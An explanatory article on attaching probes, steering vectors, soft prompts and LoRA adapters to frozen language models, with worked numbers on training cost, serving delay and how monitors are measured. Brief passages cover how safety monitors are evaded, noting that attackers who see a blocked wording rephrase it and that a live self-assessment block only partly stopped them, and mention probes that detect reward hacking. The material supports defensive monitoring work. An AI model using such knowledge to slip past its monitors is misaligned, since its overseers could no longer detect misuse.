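# Attaching small trained networks to a frozen language model: monitors, steering, learned prompts and how well they hold up

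## What it means to attach a trained part to a frozen model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers who want different behaviour can train the model further, which changes those weights, or they can leave the weights alone and train something much smaller to work alongside the model. The unchanged model is then called the frozen model, or base model, and the small addition is called an attached part. The attached part might be a classifier that flags harmful conversations, a list of numbers that makes replies more polite, or a prompt produced by training rather than written by a person. Developers can reuse one expensive model for many purposes by training a cheap attachment for each. However, an attachment may not keep working on text unlike its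 training examples.

An electricity supplier that is in court over its billing might want its customer-service assistant to avoid discussing the lawsuit and to keep a neutral tone even when a customer is shouting. Organisations wanted this kind of control before today's assistants existed. *Towards Neural Programming Interfaces* (Brown, Wingate and colleagues, 2020) argued that most organisations were reluctant to put neural networks in front of the public because they could not control the networks' phrases, tone and topics.

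### From text to the next token

A customer writes, "My bill has doubled. Is this about the lawsuit?" Software first cuts the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model swaps each token for a list of numbers, its embedding, and sends that list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token's list separately. Both steps add their result to what was already there:

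new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

The list at each stage is the token's hidden state, or activation. Because each layer only adds to the list, information carries over from one layer to the next while later layers refine it, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. After a few attention steps, the hidden state for "this" can contain information about the doubled bill.

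Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, each of which produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers per token. That makes 131,072 numbers for one token and about 2.6 million for a 20-token message. The model computes all of them to write its reply, whether or not anything is attached to it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the latest token's hidden state by one more matrix to produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A logit is a raw score for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for the whole process. Suppose the reply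 so far is "The increase comes from the" and the only possible next tokens are "lawsuit" with a logit of 2, "tariff" with 1 and "meter" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

### What training can reach when the weights are frozen

Freezing a model means that training never updates its weights. The model still uses those weights in every calculation, including the ones that train the attached part.

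Most training uses gradients. A loss function measures how wrong an output is, and the gradient gives how much, and in which direction, a small change to each adjustable number would move the loss. In a model reduced to a single frozen weight of 3, with a trainable input that starts at 1, the output is 3 × 1 = 3. If the target is 6 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 9, and its gradient with respect to the input is 2 × (3 − 6) × 3 = −18. The frozen weight is a constant in that product. With a step size of 0.05, the input rises to 1.9 and the output to 5.7, while the weight stays at 3. A real model repeats this multiplication through dozens of layers. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes gradients passing through the fixed weights to the attached part, which is the only part that changes.

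Training this way requires running the entire frozen model with access to its internals. In an example that Dettmers and colleagues give for a model of 7 billion weights, the trained weights take up 26 megabytes, while the frozen model takes up 5,048 even in compressed form. A classifier on hidden states needs less computation to train, because engineers can run the model once over the examples, store the hidden states and do all the training on the stored copies.

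### Four places to attach a part

A part attached at the input goes before the customer's message. It can be a written instruction, such as "Do not discuss legal proceedings", which needs only text access to the model. Text prompt optimisation, in which an algorithm tries many wordings and keeps the one that scores best on a set of examples, also needs only text access. A soft prompt consists of trained vectors the size of embeddings, which go before the embedded message and need not match any word in the vocabulary. Training these vectors requires gradients, and therefore full access to the model's internals, but the trained prompt is small. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) count 20,480 numbers for a five-vector prompt on a model with 11 billion weights.

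A probe reads hidden states without changing the input. The simplest version multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in one hidden state by a trained weight, adds the results and a trained constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. It has 4,097 trained numbers. To train it, the supplier would need many messages that people have labelled as touching on the lawsuit or not, along with the hidden states the model computed for each. The probe needs only read access to the model's internals.

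A part that can also write to those internals can change hidden states while the model runs. The simplest such part is a steering vector. *IDEEA* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to record hidden states on labelled conversations, derive a direction from them, and inject that direction during generation. To make replies less irritable, for example, engineers could subtract the average hidden state of irritable replies from that of neutral ones and add the difference at a chosen layer. A vector computed this way isn't strictly trained, because no gradients are involved, but it does the same job as a trained part. A steering network computes a separate change for each input.

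Adapters belong in this group too, because they alter hidden states by way of the layers that compute them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep a layer's weight matrix W₀ frozen and train two thin matrices, A and B, next to it. Where the layer used to compute W₀x from its input x, it now computes

h = W₀x + BAx

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 4, A has four rows and B has four columns, so together they hold 32,768 numbers, or 0.2% as many. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the frozen one when training begins. After training, engineers can add BA to W₀, so that replies take no longer than before, and subtract it to restore the original. An older design inserts extra layers, which can't be merged into W₀ this way. Hu and colleagues measured two versions of it on GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model, and found that single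 short requests ran 21% and 30% slower.

QLoRA adds the same thin matrices to a base model whose weights are stored in 4 bits each. *BQ-LoRA* (2026) shrinks the adapters too, to one bit per trained number. These adapters matched or beat QLoRA's average benchmark scores at every size of Qwen2.5, but on LLaMA-2 they sometimes scored below the best 16-bit adapters.

The last place to intervene is between the logits and the softmax. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "lawsuit" in the example above lowers its probability from 67% to 21% and raises that of "tariff" to 58%. Many methods train a second model to supply such adjustments, but *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) computes them from word counts in labelled text. Both approaches can work with access to the logits alone, without the hidden states. A fixed list of words is a crude way to ban a topic,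 though, because a model steered away from "lawsuit" can still write "court case" or "our dispute with the regulator".

Companies that rent a model over the internet often cannot do even this. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its text services, documents a setting that adds a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens, and another that returns the log probabilities of the output. Support varies by model, however, particularly among newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate working before they answer. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI models for its own customers, listed both settings in 2025 as unsupported with reasoning models. Developers have reported similar limits. A forum post titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message, and in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* a user of Google's service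 reports getting no log probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returns them. Customers without these settings can use only the input, out of the four places to attach a part, and the part has to be written in words.

### Monitoring and steering

A monitor classifies what is happening without changing the model's output. If a probe scores a message 0.97 for the lawsuit topic, a rule or a person must still act on that score, perhaps by substituting a stock reply or calling a human agent. Steering changes what the model writes, through the input, the hidden states or the logits. A poor monitor misses cases or raises false alarms, but the replies are still the original model's, whereas poor steering makes the replies themselves worse, possibly even in conversations unrelated to the lawsuit.

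One classifier can both score a model's text and steer the model. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) guided an unchanged GPT-2 with small classifiers, which could rank finished passages by score or supply a gradient for nudging hidden states toward a higher score. A year later, Brown and colleagues trained a separate network to edit GPT-2's hidden states, and in 2021 Lester and colleagues trained prompts. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models*, Levine, Dalmedigos and colleagues (2022) argued that parts around one frozen model could often replace fine-tuning, the standard practice of retraining a model's weights for a task.

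### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs an attached part was trained on and those it receives in use. In *Modular Deep Learning*, Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) call such shifts common in real applications and list brittleness under them among the main limitations of ordinary fine-tuned models. Freezing the base model does not remove the problem, which comes in three kinds for attached parts.

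The familiar problem is that inputs in use differ from those in training. The supplier collects its training messages during a summer when bills doubled, but in January customers write about a power cut, write in Welsh or pose as journalists. This affects steering as much as monitoring. According to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), the same intervention can work for one prompt or concept and fail for another, and the right strength also varies.

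Longer or multi-turn inputs cause problems even when the subject is familiar. A probe trained on single messages may be used on a thirty-turn conversation in which the lawsuit came up in the fourth turn and hasn't been mentioned since. Attention draws on all the earlier text, so "Is that why?" produces a different hidden state at turn thirty than it would as an opening line. The probe may therefore receive vectors unlike any in its training data, even if the words themselves were there.

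The base model can also change while customers' inputs stay the same. A probe or steering vector is fitted to one model's hidden states, and another model's may have a different length. Levine and colleagues had to train a matrix to convert one model's 768-number hidden states for use in a second model that used 4,096. A probe may fail even when the lengths match. Ferrando and colleagues show that, in a two-layer linear network, rotating the numbers in the middle and undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the output unchanged. A probe that worked on the original network would get scrambled input from the rotated one. Users of closed services also don't choose when the model changes. OpenAI gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5, sixteen months after the date on that model's original snapshot.

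### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Suppose people check 1,000 messages by hand, find that 50 concern the lawsuit, and compare their labels with the monitor's flags.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the lawsuit | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| About something else | 19 | 931 | 950 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 97.1%, which is only slightly higher than the 95% that a monitor would get by never flagging anything.

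Even a 2% false positive rate can make a monitor unusable if real cases are rare. If one message in a thousand concerns the lawsuit, a million messages contain 1,000 real cases. This monitor would catch 800 of them and raise 19,980 false alarms, about 25 for every real case it catches.

Both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises a flag. Lowering the threshold generally raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUROC (also called AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the fraction of pairs, each made of one lawsuit message and one other message, in which the lawsuit message has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. With 50 lawsuit messages and 950 others, there are 47,500 pairs, so a count of 45,125 gives an AUROC of 0.95. Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing monitors, but two monitors with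 the same AUROC can differ widely in recall at the false positive rate a company can tolerate.

Recall is also useful for evaluating steering, with a judge's classifications in place of hand labels. An and colleagues tested whether they could make a model's text toxic or non-toxic on demand, and had GPT-4o classify the results. With prompting alone, precision was 100%, meaning that every text the judge called toxic was supposed to be toxic. Recall was only 0.5%, because the model produced toxic text about once in every 200 attempts when asked for it.

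## Deciding whether to attach a part or retrain the model

The main argument for attaching a part is that fine-tuning a model on one group of tasks can make it worse at dissimilar tasks, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Levine and colleagues at the model developer AI21 Labs made this argument in 2022. A frozen model avoids the problem because its weights never change. It is also easier to extend. Adding a task to a fine-tuned model may damage its old abilities, so developers must retrain it on all the tasks together, which can cost millions of dollars for the largest models. Putting the new ability in an external part leaves the existing parts unchanged. A company can then host one large model for every use, rather than a general model plus a retrained copy for each task.

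Levine and colleagues compared T0++, a model of 11 billion weights that other researchers had fine-tuned on 55 datasets, with their own frozen model of 7 billion weights. They attached a small network to the frozen model that wrote a soft prompt for each input and added about 1% to the running time. The frozen model averaged 61.9 points and T0++ averaged 61.6. The frozen model did better at judging sentiment (91.9 against 84.6) and worse at summarising (35.9 against 40.0). The result shows that a frozen model can compete on tasks where fine-tuning was the norm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the two models also differed in design and in how much text their developers had trained them on.

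Both guarantees have limits. The frozen model forgets nothing, but with an adapter switched on it may do worse on unrelated tasks, much as a retrained model would, but engineers can switch the adapter off. Parts don't interfere with each other as long as each request uses only one. If the electricity supplier adds a politeness vector at layer 10 and runs its lawsuit probe at layer 20, the probe receives hidden states that the vector has altered.

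### Where the savings come from

Changing a model's behaviour takes training, storage, computing power to answer requests, and rechecking, and it may also make users wait longer. Attaching a part instead of retraining may greatly reduce one of these without reducing another.

| Option | Training | Storage for each use | Serving | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Updates every weight | A full copy of the model | A separate model for each use | None |
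| Adapter, merged into the weights | About two-thirds of the computation, much less memory | About 1% of the model or less | A separate model while merged | None |
| Adapter, kept separate | The same | The same | One shared model | Grows with the number in use |
| Soft prompt | Gradients pass through the whole frozen model | Kilobytes | One shared model | Small, on every request |
| Probe or steering vector | One run over the examples, then very little | Kilobytes | One shared model | Almost none |
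| Written instruction | None, unless software searches for the wording | A few lines of text | One shared model | Grows with its length |

Attaching parts reduces rechecking less than it reduces other work. If the parts run separately, developers can add one without retesting the others, but they have to retest all of them when they switch to a new base model.

The two-thirds figure for adapters comes from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments by an AI company. For a weight matrix of N by N, full fine-tuning needs about N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to the previous layer and N² to compute the gradient for the weights themselves. With LoRA, the training software skips that last step for the frozen matrix and does a much smaller amount of work, 6NR, for an adapter of rank R. The ratio is

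(2N² + 6NR) / 3N²

which comes to 67% when N is 4,096 and R is 8. The saving in memory is larger. Full fine-tuning has to store gradients and other running values for every weight, often at high precision, and usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model does. LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

### Adapters against full fine-tuning

Adapters can offer these savings and still learn as much as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of rank 1 to 512, trying many learning rates (the size of each training step) for every setting. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. Baseten (2025), a company that sells model hosting, found a similar limit on a clinical note-writing task. Adapters of rank 8 and above kept up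 with full fine-tuning even on the largest dataset, which had 30,000 examples, but those of rank 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind at that size.

In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task and receives a score, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines attribute this to how little information the scores provide. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. If each attempt yields one bit of information, right or wrong, the whole run supplies about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama has about 3 million trained numbers, which is more than enough to store that information.

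Poor settings can make adapters look worse than they are. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a developer who reuses the full fine-tuning rate may wrongly blame the adapter for poor results. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with the same number of trained weights. LoRA's performance also dropped more than full fine-tuning's when training used large batches, and raising the rank didn't help.

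Researchers disagree more about forgetting. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics but also forgot less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a starker contrast in BERT, an older and much smaller model that classifies text. After training on several tasks in turn, the fully fine-tuned model had lost 19.9% on the earlier tasks and the LoRA version only 0.6%. However, LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%, because it had learned less in the first place.

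Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, argue that comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning depend on the learning rate. They trained GPT-2 at many learning rates and saved versions along the way. For every LoRA version, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, and the pattern held for the larger Llama-2-7B on mathematics. They could reproduce the earlier finding by comparing the methods only at the learning rate that taught each one the new task best. Developers can also make full fine-tuning learn less and forget less by lowering the learning rate. Full fine-tuning's advantage depended on using the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as the model's original training, which people who download a model may not know.

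*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with five other kinds of adapter and finds that LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings, but this result only helps in choosing among adapters. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures, so models with matching scores may still behave differently on inputs that nobody tested. The evidence that adapters use fewer resources and can be removed is stronger than the evidence that they forget less.

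### Many adapters on one base model

The simplest argument for sharing one frozen model among many adapters is that it saves storage. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) puts a typical adapter at about 1% of the model's size. In its example, an adapter is 2 gigabytes, so 500 of them take up 1 terabyte. Five hundred retrained copies of the same 200-gigabyte model would take up 100 terabytes.

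A provider can't get both this saving and the zero added delay of a merged adapter, because every request to a merged model uses the same adapter. To serve 500 customers from one copy of the model, the server has to keep the adapters separate and compute BAx with the right customer's adapter for each request.

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports minimal overhead from switching among three adapters. In *LoRazor* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested more adapters, using a batch of 256 simultaneous requests. When the number of adapters in use rose from 8 to 128, the time Mistral-7B took to produce one token rose from 35.72 to 80.04 milliseconds. At those speeds, a 100-token reply would take 8 seconds instead of 3.6. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B slowed by a similar factor.

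Much of the delay came from how vLLM, a widely used serving program, divided the work. The graphics chip handled requests in blocks of 16. For each adapter, vLLM launched enough blocks for all 256 requests, so an adapter with ten requests got 16 blocks when it needed one. Launching only as many blocks for each adapter as the busiest one needed cut the time spent on adapters by about 28% when 128 were active.

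Li and colleagues also tried switching adapters off partway through a reply and letting the base model finish. On medical questions, Llama skipped 92% of its adapter steps and lost 0.63 percentage points of accuracy, but the losses were larger on mathematics and science. The complete system handled up to 3.02 times as many requests as standard vLLM, with an average loss of 1.82 points. The electricity supplier should be wary of using this shortcut with an adapter that stops its assistant from discussing the lawsuit, because the subject could come up in the last sentence of a reply, after the adapter has been switched off.

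Adapters also take up memory that the server needs for conversations. At each layer, attention computes a key vector and a value vector for each token, which the model uses to retrieve information when it processes later tokens. The server stores these vectors in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every new token. According to *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026), hundreds of adapters on a graphics chip leave too little room for this cache, so the server has to handle fewer requests at a time. With 512 adapters, shrinking them to a sixteenth of their size raised peak throughput by up to 17.9%.

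### What a monitor costs

Attaching a part saves much more computation when the part only reads the model's hidden states. A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers does 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 8,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 8 billion weights does about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 16 billion operations per token, which is about two million times as many.

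The probe needs so little computation because the main model has already computed the hidden states to write its reply. The separate classifier has to compute its own from the text. This difference matters less when the main model is larger. If both models have 8 billion weights, a classifier that reads every token doubles the computation, while the probe adds about 0.00005%. If the main model has 400 billion weights, the same classifier adds 2%.

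*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) gives a vendor's account of the saving, since its publisher, Goodfire, sells tools for examining models' internals. It calls using a second language model as a judge "slow and prohibitively expensive". To illustrate the scale, Goodfire cites an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts and assumes a couple of thousand tokens in each. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 10,700 hours to run the 8-billion-weight classifier over 2,000 tokens from every transcript, and about 20 seconds to run the probe. A company with several thousand chips could finish the classifier's run in a few hours, so Goodfire's description fits better when the judge is a far bigger model or the transcripts run to millions of tokens, as some do.

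The 20-second figure also holds only if somebody kept the hidden states. At two bytes per number, a single layer's hidden states for all those transcripts would fill about 7.9 petabytes. Without them, engineers who train a new probe today and want to check last month's conversations must run the original model over the text again, which cancels the saving in compute. Probes take the least compute on live traffic, where the model is already producing the hidden states.

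### When a plain instruction is enough

Most companies that rent a model can send it only text, so they can't use probes, steering vectors or soft prompts. A company could instead host a model with downloadable weights, but running the servers may cost far more than the probe saves. Otherwise, it can write an instruction or pass the text to a separate classifier. The classifier needs only text, so it would keep running if the company changed its main model.

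Even companies with full access may not need a trained part. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a forum post about the BELLS benchmark, compares commercial supervision products with general language models on requests that vary in how harmful they are and how heavily the user disguises them. The specialised products did poorly, while general models with a basic prompt did relatively well. Anthropic, which could attach any part to its Claude models, also relies on language models for monitoring. Its *building safeguards for claude* describes running several classifiers at once, all of them Claude models that are either prompted or specially fine-tuned.

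Monitors of this sort require a lot of computation. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a switch to a classifier that reads both the user's messages and the model's replies. The switch cut successful attacks on the model's safeguards by more than half but increased computation by 50%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that later changes, including a lightweight first stage that passes on only suspicious exchanges, reduced the system's computation by a factor of 40.

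### Self-assessment

In October 2026 Anthropic described a way to get a language model's judgement of a conversation without a second reading of it. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking it to assess the conversation so far. Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm was involved, whether it refused and how urgently a person should look. The user never sees the instruction or the assessment, and neither becomes part of the later conversation.

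Self-assessment takes little extra compute because the conversation is already in the KV cache. If a customer's message and the reply total 2,000 tokens, the instruction 20 and the assessment 10, self-assessment processes 30 extra tokens, or 1.5% of the original exchange. A second copy of the model would have to process all 2,000 tokens and then write its verdict. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the system, gives the measured overhead on Anthropic's own traffic as under 2%. The overhead would be proportionally higher for a service with short chats, since the same 30 tokens would add 15% to a 200-token exchange.

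On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment had a recall of 78% at a 1% false positive rate, and 94% for high-priority cases. Zhang and colleagues measured recall against the verdicts of a stronger prompted classifier, so harmful conversations that both systems missed don't lower these figures. 凤凰网 reports a test on four model sizes in which recall at the same false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, so a company with a small model can't expect similar results.

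If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, Fable 5's rates would produce about 13 false flags for every correct one. Anthropic reduces the burden by grouping each day's flags by organisation and sending accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety team, according to 凤凰网. A customer with 100 harmless conversations would get about one false flag on average, while an organised fraud should produce many flags. In one case the system found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

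Self-assessment was much less effective as a live block. It reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers can see which wording was blocked and try another. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where attackers don't get that feedback.

Strictly speaking, this is retraining rather than an attached part. Anthropic first trained Claude on example assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct format, categories and priorities. In the first stage, the researchers computed the loss only on the assessment, so that Claude would learn to judge harmful requests without learning to imitate them. When they left out all examples of fraud or all examples of cyberattacks, recall on the missing category barely fell. A company that rents a model could ask it the same question at the end of each conversation,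 but the model would lack this training, and the cost would depend on whether the provider reuses its cache.

### Matching the choice to the situation

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The company rents a model and can only send text | A written instruction, with a separate text classifier if it needs a monitor | The classifier has to read everything again |
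| The company runs the model and wants to flag one known topic in live traffic | A linear probe | Needs labelled examples and a recheck with every new base model |
| The company trains a very capable model and wants to find many kinds of misuse | Self-assessment in the background | Weak as a live block, and poor on small models |
| The company wants to search old conversations | A text classifier | Expensive for long transcripts |
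| One new skill or style, with up to tens of thousands of examples | A LoRA adapter, merged into the weights | That copy of the model then serves only one purpose |
| Many customers who each need different behaviour | Separate adapters on one shared model | Replies slow down as more adapters are in use at once |
| Billions of tokens of new material to learn | Full fine-tuning | Highest training cost, and a full copy to store |

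## Building a monitor that reads hidden states

To build a linear probe, engineers decide what to flag, collect labelled text, store the hidden states that the frozen model computes for it, train a small classifier on them, and set a threshold. Training takes minutes or hours, but collecting good labels takes longer. A probe trained on bad labels can get a nearly perfect test score and still fail in use.

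### Defining the target

The electricity supplier could start with the rule "messages about the lawsuit", but two people applying it would soon disagree, for example about whether to include a customer who writes "I saw you on the news again" or one who threatens to sue over a broken meter. A written definition should settle such cases before anyone labels thousands of messages.

A topic is the easiest target because it is visible in the text. A labeller can usually identify it from one message, and a program that only counts words often can too. *Structured but Silent* (2026) measures how much hidden states add to what the text alone provides. Its probes predicted, along three axes, what kind of capability a user's request called for. On ordinary requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three right 94% of the time, against 83% to 86% for three classifiers given only the text. On 220 requests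 with misleading wording, the probes dropped to 60% and the text classifiers to between 36% and 39%. The supplier might therefore find that a word-based filter handles most lawsuit messages, and that a probe helps mainly with customers who never use the obvious words.

Style is harder to detect because the evidence is spread over many tokens. No single word makes "Perhaps we could look at the bill together, if that's all right?" tentative. Style also tends to vary with subject and length, so a probe trained on polite billing questions and rude complaints about power cuts could learn to detect the subject instead of the politeness.

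*Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) tries to hold the topic fixed by comparing each user's own writing with neutral text that a model generated for the same input. Its probes separated the two with an AUC above 0.85 at every layer, but they may partly have learned to tell human writing from machine writing.

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, avoided this problem by having GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and uses of "we", which earlier research associates with women's writing. The other was more direct. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B distinguished the two versions with 98.8% accuracy. Counting hedges might have worked nearly as well, since GPT-4 had inserted them on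 purpose.

### Why labels for bias come from matched pairs

Van Koevering and Field's probe detects a way of writing, but the bias was in how models replied to it. Across four models, more tentative requests tended to get plainer replies, and GPT-4's replies also tended to be less formal. No single reply would have looked wrong to a reader. The difference appeared only when the researchers compared replies to two requests for the same thing.

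They also added a man's or a woman's name for the sign-off. A probe identified the name's gender with 71.7% accuracy, but the name had no significant effect on the replies. The comparison isn't exact, because the probe used Llama and the test of replies used GPT-4, but it illustrates that a model's hidden states can contain information about a group without the model treating that group differently.

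Labels for bias therefore have to come from matched pairs, inputs that differ only in a group or viewpoint. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 political sentences and had seven models judge the sentiment towards the person named. The judgements changed with the name for every model and language tested. The supplier could similarly send one complaint under two names and ask people whether either customer got worse treatment. In live traffic only one version of each complaint exists, so a probe trained on these labels would have to estimate how the customer would have been treated in the missing version. Rerunning a sample of conversations with the names changed would be slower but more direct.

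Probes for political viewpoint need the same care. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about 10,000 statements, with left-leaning and right-leaning versions on each of 17 topics. Without this pairing, a probe might learn that one side talks more about taxes. The researchers also trained separate probes for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions, because the labels "left" and "right" can conflate them. France's National Front, for example, is often called far right but supports some left-leaning economic policies. Across eight models, the probes also performed well on statements from outside the training distribution. They detect the leaning of a statement, so finding out whether a model favours one side would still require comparing its replies.

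Matched pairs can also make a probe look better than it will be in use. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) tested probes for gender, race, religion and age on six models. On matched pairs, such as the same sentence written about a man and about a woman, the probes had an AUC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and group. On sets of 300 sentences in which only 30% mentioned a group and the rest had random labels, AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

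Most of that drop is unavoidable. If someone picks one sentence from each class, there is a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that neither mentions a group, in which case the probe can only guess. Even if it ranks every other pair correctly, its AUC is 0.51 + 0.49/2, or about 0.755. Hai and Li show that, under their assumptions, a more complicated classifier could not do better. With 300 sentences, they estimate that at least 5% or 6% must mention a group before a test can distinguish a working probe from chance. A company that gets a score near 0.5 on data with fewer mentions should report that its test was too weak, rather than that the model is unbiased. A score of 1.000 doesn't show bias either, because any model that processes the sentence correctly will represent "man" and "woman" differently.

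### Extracting hidden states and choosing a layer

The labelled examples that engineers run through the frozen model should have the same format as live traffic, including any standing instructions, because earlier text affects every later hidden state. With 4,096 numbers per token, one layer's hidden states for 5,000 messages of 100 tokens each take up about 4 gigabytes. Keeping only the average hidden state for each message reduces this to about 41 megabytes.

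No single layer works best for everything. Van Koevering and Field's probe for writing style was most accurate at layer 5 of 28. Hai and Li scanned every layer of two small models and found that the last was never the best, while layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight cases. But in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, AUC rose with depth. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) also reports better results from deeper layers, with probes for a text's genre. Early layers may be enough for targets that depend on particular words, such as "woman" or "maybe", whereas a genre or a person's writing style may take more processing. This is only a guess, because the studies used different models and data.

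Engineers train a quick probe at every layer, or every few layers, and compare the probes by cross-validation. They split the training examples into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Both members of a matched pair must go in the same part. Otherwise some test sentences will be almost identical to ones the probe trained on, and its score will be too high. Hai and Li went further and kept all sentences built from the same template context together.

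### Training the probe

A logistic probe turns a hidden state h into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of trained weights, w · h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h, and b is the trained constant. If w · h + b is 3.5, the score is 0.97.

Training looks for the w and b that minimise this loss over N labelled examples:

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

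The label y is 1 for a lawsuit message and 0 for any other. If the probe gives a real lawsuit message a score of 0.97, that message adds only 0.03 to the sum. The same score for a question about meter readings adds 3.5. For each example, the gradient with respect to w, leaving aside the last term, is (p − y)h. Each training step therefore moves w towards the hidden states of lawsuit messages that scored too low and away from those of other messages that scored too high. The resulting w is a direction in the space of hidden states. Xu and Sheng (2026) use such directions to change a model's style in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, though they compute theirs from averages.

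The last term penalises large weights, which matters because a probe with 4,097 adjustable numbers can almost always separate a few thousand examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence that a probe works. Engineers choose the strength of the penalty, λ, by testing several values on examples outside the training set, as *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) does with this same loss.

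### Combining the scores of many tokens

A message has one hidden state per token, but the supplier needs one score per message. The simplest solution is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states of all T tokens:

score = w · (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T + b

Because the probe is linear, scoring each token and averaging the scores gives the same answer. The score then goes through σ as before.

Mean pooling gives every token equal weight, including "the". Attention-weighted pooling trains a second vector, q, to decide how much each token should count:

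a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_u exp(q · h_u)

score = Σ_t a_t (v · h_t)

The first formula is a softmax, so the weights a_t add up to 1. The vector v replaces w. Suppose a message has four tokens, and v gives the first three a score of 0 and the last, "lawsuit", a score of 8. Mean pooling gives the message a score of 2. If q · h is 0 for the first three tokens and 2 for "lawsuit", then "lawsuit" gets 71% of the weight and the message's score rises to 5.7.

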